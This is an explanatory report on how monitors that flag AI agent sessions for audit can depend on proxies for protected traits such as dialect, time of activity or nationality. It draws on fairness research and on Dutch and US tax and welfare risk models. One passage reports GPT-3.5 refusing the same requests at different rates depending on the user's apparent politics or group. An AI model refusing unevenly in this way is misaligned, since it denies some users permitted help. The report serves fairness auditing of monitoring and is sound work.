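A falling flag rate is the hardest result to interpret, and managers may be tempted to report it as progress. It may mean that agents are behaving better or that a retrained monitor has stopped raising false alarms. But it could also mean that some traffic no longer reaches the monitor, or that the monitor has learned from its past misses to ignore similar behavior.

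Precision doesn't settle the question either, because it can rise while the trigger misses more real cases. Suppose flags fall from 138 a day to 60, of which 24 are real. Precision rises from 28% to 40%, and the reviewers have far less to do. But if there are still 50 real cases a day, the trigger now misses 26 of them instead of 12. Detection of planted cases of similar difficulty would fall from 76% to about 48%, and the company would see the drop within a month.

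## How a flag comes to depend on a proxy for a protected trait

A trigger's false flags can fall mostly on one group of users while its detection rate and precision stay the same for years. Those two figures don't show the disparity because they are averaged over all users. It can arise whenever a feature that raises the score is more common in one group than in another.

A flag can come to depend on a feature that is a proxy for a protected trait in several ways. The company may choose it as a signal, a monitor may learn it from auditors' biased findings, an anomaly detector may react to it because it is rare, or a reviewer may mistake a way of writing for a sign of bad intent.

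### How a person's traits reach an agent's record

The person an agent works for writes its instructions, supplies its files and owns the accounts it uses, so the record of a session contains a lot of information about that person.

| In the record | Traits it can reveal | Why it might raise a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language or dialect of the instructions | Ethnicity, national origin | The monitor learned mostly from standard English |
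| Names in files and messages | Ethnicity, religion, sex | Unfamiliar names look like unusual recipients |
| Time of activity | Religion, disability, national origin | Odd hours can mean that someone has stolen the account |
| Location | Ethnicity, national origin | A new place can mean the same |
| Payment method | National origin | Fraudsters also use prepaid cards |
| Assistive technology, such as a screen reader or dictation | Disability | Input arrives in an unusual rhythm or order |
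| Websites visited | Religion, disability, national origin | Few other sessions go there |

Suppose the owner of the firm with the invoice agent moved from Morocco, has no local credit history and pays for the agent with a prepaid card. During Ramadan he does his accounts after midnight, and his instructions mix English and French. Nobody has recorded his religion or national origin, and each of these details has many other explanations, but together they make both easy to guess. A monitor that scores the details separately could add points for the hour, the card and the language, penalising him three times for much the same thing.

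The proxies a monitor can pick up depend on its input. Software that only counts payments has the time of each payment but no access to dialect. An AI model that reads the whole session has access to nearly everything in the table. It may also read the agent's own guesses about the user, which could remain even after names and addresses are redacted. For instance, the agent might reason that the user seems new to the country and needs the tax form explained.

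The record also reveals traits of people the user deals with. If unfamiliar names raise the score, a user whose customers mostly come from a country where those names are common will get more flags, whatever the user's own origin.

### What counts as using a proxy

Nearly every feature of a session correlates slightly with some trait, so correlation alone doesn't show that a flag depends on a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision procedure as using a proxy when one of its components is strongly associated with the protected trait and influences the result. A component can be a single input or an intermediate value the software computes, such as whether a postcode is on a certain list.

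Their example is a bank that decides on home loans in two mostly white postcodes and two mostly black ones. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, it uses a proxy, because its postcode check is associated with race and decides the outcome. If it lends only in one white postcode and one black one, it still reads the applicant's postcode, from which anyone could guess their race. But it isn't using a proxy, because whether the applicant lives in one of those two postcodes is not associated with race.

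The component and the trait each have to predict the other. Without this requirement, almost every model with many inputs would fail, because enough harmless details together can predict nearly any trait.

A bank can also hide its use of a proxy by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, until the approval rates for black and white applicants match. A monitor could do something similar by accident if it flagged one group for working at night and the other for another harmless habit. So a monitor can flag both groups at equal rates and still use a proxy.

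For this reason, Datta and colleagues look for proxies inside the program instead of judging it only by its results. Their method searches the components of models such as decision trees and logistic regressions. It would be hard to apply to an AI model that reads a whole session, because no single step in that model's calculation checks a surname.

Deleting the trait from the data prevents only its direct use. A monitor trained without ethnicity data will still give weight to language or postcode if either helps it match the labels it learns from. Deletion also makes the problem harder to find, since nobody can measure a component's association with an unrecorded trait.

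### Two groups, one rule about the night

Suppose the company's users belong to two groups that behave equally well. Night-time activity occurs in 5% of group A's sessions and 40% of group B's. The monitor treats it as suspicious, so harmless sessions with night-time activity draw false alarms 1% of the time, and other harmless sessions 0.1% of the time. The false alarm rates are then

group A: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.145%

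group B: 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 0.1% = 0.46%.

Group B's false-flag rate is more than three times group A's, even though the monitor treats any two night-time sessions alike, whoever runs them. If group B runs 10,000 of the company's 100,000 daily sessions, it gets about 46 of the day's 177 false flags, or 26% of the false flags for 10% of the sessions. Over a year of 200 sessions, a user's chance of at least one false flag is about 25% in group A and about 60% in group B.

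Precision also differs between the groups. If 0.05% of each group's sessions warrant an audit and the monitor detects 60% of them in both groups, about 17% of flags on group A are real, compared with 6% on group B. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in New York's police stops of Black and Hispanic people.

A company could easily overlook this feature if it searched for proxies by their strength. Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect proxy):

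association = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z).

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the component X once the trait Z is known. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z once X is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both. For night-time activity in two groups of equal size, these are about 0.63, 0.86 and 1.63 bits, so the association is only 0.09. It is low because most sessions in both groups run by day, and a daytime session reveals little about which group it came from.

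Influence, the chance that a verdict changes if the component takes the value it has in another, randomly chosen case, also looks small. If night-time activity simply adds points to sessions that are otherwise alike, about 0.3% of verdicts would change. But only about 0.3% of harmless sessions are flagged at all. A company that ignored any feature with an association below 0.1 or an influence below 1% would ignore one that triples a group's false alarm rate.

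### Labels that repeat an auditor's mistakes

A company can end up using night-time activity as a signal even if it would never choose to, because a monitor trained on audit findings learns to flag whatever the auditors tended to mark as misconduct.

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 flagged sessions from each group, and 100 in each group really warranted an audit. The auditors wrongly record misconduct in 5% of group A's harmless sessions and 15% of group B's, perhaps because they read group B's instructions through a poor machine translation. They therefore record 145 cases in group A and 235 in group B. A monitor trained on these findings will rate sessions with features typical of group B as about 60% riskier, although the true risk is the same in both groups.

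Ordinary testing won't reveal the error if the same auditors labelled the test cases. A monitor that copied all their mistakes would get a perfect score, while one that judged both groups correctly would appear to miss 135 cases in group B.

A score can also include past suspicion as a feature. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) gives the example of risk assessments that count a person's arrests. This count can overstate the risk for African Americans because of racial disparities in arrests. A user's number of earlier flags would work the same way. After 200 sessions, the average user in group B has 0.92 false flags on file and the average user in group A has 0.29. If earlier flags raise the score, the gap between the groups will widen, much as in the feedback loops of predictive policing.

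### Why small groups look unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't use auditors' labels, so it can't reproduce their mistakes, but it flags whatever is rare, including the sessions of any small group. If 2% of users write in Vietnamese, their sessions will be far from the average on every feature that depends on language. A rule against uncommon names has the same effect. Ding and colleagues recall that Google and Facebook tried to block users with uncommon names in 2011, which risked discriminating against people with African first names.

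In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) measured the effect with an autoencoder, a detector that compresses each case and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs common cases well, so a large error marks an outlier. The detector didn't receive the protected trait. True outliers made up 5% of each group, so a good detector would have flagged the groups at the same rate. The table also includes FairOD, the researchers' version of the detector designed to treat groups more equally.

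| Data | Majority and minority | Flagged by the standard detector | Flagged by FairOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | Two artificial groups | 2.6% and 12.8% | 5.0% and 5.0% |
| Tweets | Mainstream and African-American dialect | 3.7% and 10.2% | 4.9% and 5.3% |
| Credit card customers | Over 25, and 25 or younger | 4.5% and 6.4% | 4.7% and 6.6% |
| Census records | Men and women | 3.6% and 4.3% | 5.0% and 5.1% |

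The mechanism is clearest in the simulated data, where one of the two features differed between the groups but was unrelated to being an outlier. The standard detector still flagged the minority almost five times as often as the majority.

The tweets are closer to what a monitor of agents reads. The true outliers there were abusive tweets, and the detector was almost useless at finding them. Its AUROC was 0.57 for mainstream tweets and 0.55 for those in African-American dialect, where 0.5 is chance. A detector can therefore be nearly blind to misconduct and still separate people by dialect. (Software had guessed the dialect of each tweet, so some of the group labels may be wrong.)

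FairOD's training penalises any correlation between the score and the trait. It also tries to preserve the original ranking within each group, so that the detector can't equalise flag rates by picking minority cases at random. It uses the trait in training but not when it scores new cases. It nearly closed the gap in flag rates for tweets but left the gap for young credit card customers unchanged. Even with nearly equal flag rates, it wasn't good at finding abuse in the tweets, with an AUROC of 0.57.

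Being rare can make a group more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector and the data. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups with equal shares of outliers, removed up to 80% of one group, and ran several detectors on the remaining data. An isolation forest flagged more of the shrunken group and raised more false alarms on it, because points in a thinly populated region are easier to isolate. A method called local outlier factor did the opposite when the outliers lay in clusters. It compares each point's distance from its neighbours with the distances among those neighbours, so the smaller group's outliers stood out less in their sparse surroundings.

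The same method did badly when a group consisted of several distinct subgroups. It flagged more and more of these subgroups and eventually stopped flagging anyone from the other group. A category such as "Asian" users, which covers people with many languages and customs, could have this structure. None of the four detectors in the study, including FairOD, did well under every condition. In these simulations, 5% or 10% of cases were outliers, far more than the company's 0.05%, so the results are better evidence of the direction of each detector's errors than of their size.

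Checking one trait at a time can miss a flag's dependence on a combination of traits. *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) gives an example with eight people, four of whom a detector flags. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, the same proportions as among the four people not flagged. But the flagged group consists of all the married men and all the unmarried women.

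Davidson and Ravi's test searches for combinations of traits that fit the flagged people better than the rest. On census data, no combination fitted everyone that five classic detectors had flagged and nobody else, but they consider all five detectors unfair under looser versions of the test. That conclusion needs caution because the traits, which included education and family relationships, had 36 possible values between them. These values allow almost 69 billion combinations, some of which may fit the flagged people by chance or for innocent reasons. Davidson and Ravi want a person to judge whether each combination the search finds is unfair.

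### When a reviewer reads style as intent

A person or AI model reviewing a session has to infer what the user meant from their wording. Suppose one user, who learned English as an adult, tells the invoice agent, "Pay this today, no need to ask anybody." Another writes, "Could you get this paid today? I've already cleared it with everyone." Both have permission and mean the same thing, but the first sounds like someone avoiding oversight.

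Tests of software meant to detect AI-written text show how writing style can lead to false accusations. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays. Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a thesis by the study's lead author, gives the results in detail. The detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but on 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, they wrongly labelled an average of 61% as AI-written.

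Using several detectors didn't solve the problem. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. A company that required every stage of a cascade to agree before flagging a session would still produce unequal false alarms if all the stages reacted to the same style.

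The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their words. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple phrases, so their text can resemble a model's. A monitor that treats unusual wording as suspicious could flag the same writers for the opposite reason, because of unidiomatic phrases.

The students who wrote the two sets of essays differed in age and task as well as first language, so the researchers tested the effect of changing only the wording. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them, even though AI had now helped to write them. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more, but this is weaker evidence because those essays were now partly AI-written and the flags were partly right. The TOEFL result meets both of Datta's conditions,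 because plain vocabulary is associated with being a non-native writer and changing it changed how many essays the detectors flagged.

Language models can also react to dialect even when nobody mentions race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) links dialect to three kinds of judgement, and judging criminality is uncomfortably close to assigning a suspicion score.

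*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals also varied with who the user appeared to be. Each conversation opened with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request for something the model sometimes refuses to give, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests. Across more than 225,000 requests, the model refused 76% of those for conservative political arguments from users who had described themselves as liberal, but 44% from conservatives. For liberal arguments, it refused 68% of requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals.

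Even support for an American football team, which had no bearing on the request, acted as a proxy for politics. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more the model treated invented fans of that team like conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42.

The results for protected traits are less secure. For requests about illegal or censored information, which are the closest to what a monitor looks for, the model refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. But each group had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT, and refusal rates for these requests also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. Some of the differences between groups may come from other details in the biographies. For example, the Asian-American biographies always named the country the family had come from, while the white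 and Black ones often didn't. The results for political requests are stronger because two sets of biographies for the same group produced no significant difference.

Removing identifying text from what a reviewer reads may not be enough if the first monitor is a probe. Li and colleagues cite research that directly altered a chatbot's internal representation of its audience. A probe reads the same kind of internal representation, so its score could depend on the model's impression of the user even if the probe's designers never intended it.

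Neither these studies nor the laboratories' published accounts of their monitoring measure whether a monitor of AI agents falsely flags some groups of users more often than others. The experiments on detectors and guardrails also used systems from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages don't describe current ones. Karne's tests are more recent, from 2026, and found that the same thresholds produced more false alarms on one collection of messages than on another. But the collection with more false alarms contained more English than the other and differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that current monitors treat any language worse.

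### Correlated signals worth keeping

If a company removed every feature that correlates with a protected trait, it would lose signals that protect its users. For example, a login from an unusual country correlates with national origin, because people with relatives abroad travel to see them. But it can also mean that someone has stolen the account, and the victim may belong to the group that the signal burdens.

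A foreign login is weaker evidence of a hijacked account when harmless sessions often begin with one. Suppose that in both group A and group B, one session in 10,000 runs on a hijacked account, and half of those sessions begin with a foreign login. Among harmless sessions, 1% in group A and 10% in group B also begin with one. A session that begins with a foreign login then has about a 0.5% chance of running on a hijacked account in group A, but only about 0.05% in group B.

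If an audit costs 60 dollars and can prevent a loss of 30,000 dollars, it pays for itself when the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. Auditing sessions with foreign logins is worthwhile in group A but not in group B, where each audit would save an average of only 15 dollars. If group B runs a tenth of all sessions, the probability over both groups together is about 0.26%, so a monitor calibrated on all users would send all sessions with foreign logins to audit. Its estimate would be right on average, but too low for group A and too high for group B.

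The company can't simply set a different threshold for each group. Shekhar and colleagues point out that using a protected trait to make the decision is unlawful in many settings, including employment. The company can instead check something more specific, such as whether this account has logged in from that country before. A user who visits her parents every spring would then raise the score only on the first visit. The company can also respond less intrusively by asking the user to confirm the login by phone, which takes seconds and doesn't expose her files to an auditor.

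Whether to keep a proxy is partly a moral and legal question. Datta and colleagues use software to find proxies, then leave that decision to human judgement. In US law, business necessity can excuse a practice that affects groups unequally. Even a high correlation doesn't always make something a proxy in law. Hairstyle can be highly correlated with race, for example, but it doesn't count as a proxy because the law treats it as voluntary.

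Ding and colleagues go further, arguing that penalising groups at different rates may be appropriate if evidence shows that their rates of misconduct really differ. For agent sessions, that evidence can't come from the flags, because auditors will find more misconduct in the groups they audit more often. A difference between two groups' averages is also no reason to suspect a member whose own sessions look ordinary.

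A correlated feature is useful only if it helps to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones within each group. A foreign login helps in both groups, though much less in group B. Night-time activity may not help in either. Anderson proposed watching for activity at odd hours in 1980, when a person had to be at the keyboard, but an agent can run a scheduled job while its owner is asleep.

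## What tax and welfare risk flags have shown about proxies

Published accounts of agent monitoring don't include false alarm rates by user group, so the best evidence on how flags come to depend on proxies in practice comes from tax and welfare offices. Their systems work much like an escalation trigger: software scores a large population, and officials examine a small part of it. Some have run for years, and outside regulators, academics and journalists have studied them, sometimes with access to the model.

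The percentages below don't carry over to agents, though the same mechanisms could operate there. A welfare model scores people on facts about their lives, such as savings and earlier benefits, while an agent monitor scores a piece of work in which the user's traits appear incidentally. Fraud is also more common in welfare than misuse is in the example with 100,000 sessions. A council representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam put fraudulent applications at about 3%, 60 times the base rate in that example, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most welfare models also read a table with fixed columns, so an investigator can change one column and see how the score changes. That test isn't available for language when an AI model reads a whole session, because language has no column of its own.

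### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy. The scores helped determine which applications officials treated as incorrect and possibly fraudulent.

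The Dutch tax office's risk model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as one of its inputs. Amnesty found that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores and called it racial profiling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

The data protection authority objected to the same input because the tax authority didn't need it. Its statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, also criticises the tax authority for keeping old records of dual nationality, which still covered some 1.4 million people in May 2018, and for using applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud.

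Requiring a proxy to be necessary is a stricter test than requiring it to improve accuracy. A company might find that accounts from one country produce more confirmed cases and add country to its monitor's inputs. The monitor might then rank sessions slightly better, but the company would still have to explain why it couldn't look at the agents' actions instead.

A risk flag's dependence on a trait is easiest to find when the trait is itself an input, because anyone who reads the list of inputs can see it. The trait is also simple to remove, though other inputs may then act as proxies for it.

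Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and it remains unclear how many of the parents the model selected. Officials could use its scores to choose whom to examine, but they also decided how harshly to treat the families they examined.

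The government accepted the regulator's findings, which the junior finance minister endorsed again in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The regulator fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A further fine of 3.7 million euros followed in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected tax fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). The tax authority abandoned the model after the scandal.

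### Language in Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city released by mistake.

The city investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. People could lose part or all of their benefit over small errors.

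The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which used up to nine questions about a person and corrected errors left by earlier trees. The city trained it on past investigations labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but the "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports considers the language inputs the strongest proxies for ethnicity in Rotterdam's model. The city's court of audit had named fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to unwanted discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a government advisory body, says that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

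To measure an input's effect, the journalists made two copies of the data that differed only in that input, such as one where everyone was a man and one where everyone was a woman. They ran the model on both and compared each person's two scores. They also built invented profiles one trait at a time. One profile's score rose as they added the traits of a migrant man in crowded housing in an ethnically mixed neighbourhood, and rose further when they made him young and gave him poor Dutch. The score for a mother with money problems also rose as they added her traits.

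These tests show that the traits raised scores, but not that they led to more false flags, because the journalists had no data on how often investigations of each group found fraud. The journalists also had to test the model on its training data, which didn't represent all of the city's welfare recipients.

Still, the model predicted so poorly that it is hard to defend the differences as real differences in risk. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that found something, the top tenth of the list would have contained about 15% of all such cases.

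Rotterdam had written software to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented at the top of the list, but it told the journalists that it never used it. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it couldn't eliminate. External auditors had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents had no way to tell whether the model had flagged them, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city put the system on hold in 2021, although some later accounts credit the journalists with ending it in 2023.

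The head of Rotterdam's income department said the city had disclosed the model so that it and other governments could learn about the risks. Under a policy adopted since then, the city says it uses no algorithm that bases decisions, directly or indirectly, on data traceable to a person's origin. Read literally, this policy would rule out almost any model with many inputs. Datta and colleagues define proxy use in a way that avoids this result.

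### What the US tax authority was looking for

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it when automatically selecting returns for audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014, and found similar results for other years.

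Because tax returns don't record race, the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method divided each taxpayer between the groups, so that someone with a 30% probability counted as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers. That difference of 0.81 percentage points is probably too low, because dividing taxpayers this way blurs the groups. The second method fitted a straight line to the relation between that probability and the audit rate. It gave a difference of 1.34 points, which is probably too high. To check that the true gap lay between these figures, the researchers matched some returns to North Carolina records in which people had stated their own race.

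Between 70% and 73% of the racial gap in audit rates came from Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) being audited at a higher rate than other claimants. The EITC is a benefit the IRS pays to workers on low and moderate incomes. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

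Elzayn and colleagues traced much of this inequality to the selection model's target, the outcome it was supposed to predict. Public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. The researchers used the IRS's random audits, whose outcomes were known for everyone selected, to simulate selection with a different target. Each simulation audited 1.45% of EITC claimants.

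| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Highest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

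The last two rows assume perfect foresight, which no tax authority has. This assumption removes prediction errors, so the rows show only the effect of the target.

Changing the target reversed the disparity because Black and non-Black claimants tended to make different errors. Audits found a wrongly claimed child or other dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of non-Black claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that the rules may contribute to this gap, since someone who lives with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child even if they help support the child. The people who underreported the most tax were disproportionately non-Black. They usually had business income and hid so much of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. A model that predicts only credit overclaims gives them low priority, because the credit is a small part of what they owe.

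A company could make the same choice without noticing. Suppose it trains its monitor to predict breaches of its terms of use, and the most common breach is several people sharing one account. If family firms in one ethnic group share accounts more often, the monitor will flag their agents more often. Even if every flag were correct, the company would be auditing shared passwords instead of leaked customer files.

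The IRS had a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits because those audits are cheap. An EITC audit cost about $370 on average if the return included substantial business income, and about $23 if it didn't. Changing the target from predicted credit overclaims to predicted total underreporting would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33, but would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax.

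That is worth the money if the IRS can hire more examiners, but may not be if it can't. The budget for 1,000 audits aimed at credits would pay for only about 100 of the others. At these averages, the 1,000 audits would find about $6 million and the 100 about $1 million, although the most promising 100 returns would yield more than the average. Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

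The target explains only part of the disparity. If the IRS had predicted credit overclaims perfectly, the gap between Black and non-Black claimants would have been about 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 in the actual audits. The researchers found signs that prediction errors account for some of the rest. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to help check who may claim a child, and the father's details were missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. Missing information can therefore act as a proxy too. In the invoice example, the owner with no local credit history could face the same problem.

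In a September 2023 letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) wrote that the agency's internal work had validated the general finding. He promised substantially fewer audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting returns. Fewer audits would affect fewer people, but could leave the ratio among EITC claimants unchanged.

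Outside reviewers have since found the repair incomplete. GAO found that some of the risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. GAO also recommended guidance on using fairness research when planning audits. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* records that in January 2025 the IRS expected to finish that work a year later.

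In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the IRS had reduced Earned Income Tax Credit audits and had developed and tested two new models for selecting audits, but had no results yet. In the full title of its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), TIGTA also wrote that the process for reducing racial disparity "Needs to Be Defined". Two years after the IRS acknowledged the disparity, nobody outside the IRS could tell whether the new models had reduced it.

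### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019, and it tried to avoid discrimination from the start. The model would screen each new application and send suspicious ones to investigators, a job caseworkers had done until then. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

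Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. Applications scoring above 0.56 would go to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit an applicant's home.

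The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved. The council of welfare recipients and advocates objected, and the city dropped some inputs in response. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was out of proportion to the small amount of fraud.

The city tested the first version on about a year of recent applications and had investigators check those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Nationality wasn't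 an input, so the difference had to come from the inputs the model did use.

The choice of measure mattered. When judged by the share of flags that were wrong, the same model treated Dutch applicants worse, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants.

Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

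To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. As an invented example, suppose the training data contained 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, and investigators had found problems with 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones. The city could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, which makes about 50 in both groups. Opposite adjustments to the cases without problems would keep each group's total at 100. The model would then be less likely to treat features typical of non-Western applicants as signs of a problem. This corrects past investigators' error if they were too suspicious of that group, but discards some true information if the groups really differed.

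When the city retested the corrected model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city hadn't checked parents, and the journalists found this gap later.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This is how the errors fell at each stage.

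| | More false flags by nationality | More false flags by sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed at its main purpose. Smart Check sent more applications to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the ones that warranted investigation.

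The excess of flags probably arose because the city had labelled more than half of the training cases as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of live applications deserved investigation, the correction for base rates described earlier would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags.

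The reversed bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, so weights that balanced the groups in the old cases may have overcorrected in the new ones. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean 80 men and about 98 women were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes equally. The pilot could show that fairness in the earlier test did not guarantee fairness in live use, but it was probably too small to measure the new bias precisely.

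The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed the same applications. The accuracy comparison is more reliable if Pulitzer Center's account is right. The journalists never saw individual records, for privacy reasons. They designed tests that the city ran, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

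The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. Both claims predate the pilot results. A company that publishes fairness tests of its monitor should date them and replace them when live results differ.

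Amsterdam has gone back to its caseworkers. When the city measured their errors, it found that they disproportionately affected women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Pressure to stop using such models continues elsewhere in the Netherlands. On 8 May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

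## How to test for proxy-based flags and remove them

Amsterdam's first welfare model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on one measure and Dutch applicants worse on another. A company that tests its own trigger will also find that measures conflict, so it has to know what each test measures. The first test compares error rates between groups of users to establish whether there is a gap. Later tests help to find the cause of the gap and the trade-offs of removing it.

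### Error rates by group

A company can measure false alarm rates by group without much extra auditing. Ordinary audits already identify the false flags, and because nearly all sessions are harmless, the company can divide each group's false flags by its total sessions. Under the night-time rule described earlier, group A gets about 130 false flags a day from 90,000 sessions, and group B gets about 46 from 10,000. At group A's rate, group B would get 14 or 15, so the gap is clear after one day. The gap would take longer to show in a similar group with only 200 sessions a day. Over 20 days, that group would get about 18 false flags, compared with about 6 at group A's rate.

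Detection rates are much harder to compare because they depend on cases the trigger missed. Random audits find too few of those to compare groups, so planted sessions work better. If the trigger flags 76 of 100 planted sessions written in the style of one group and 60 of 100 in the style of another, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

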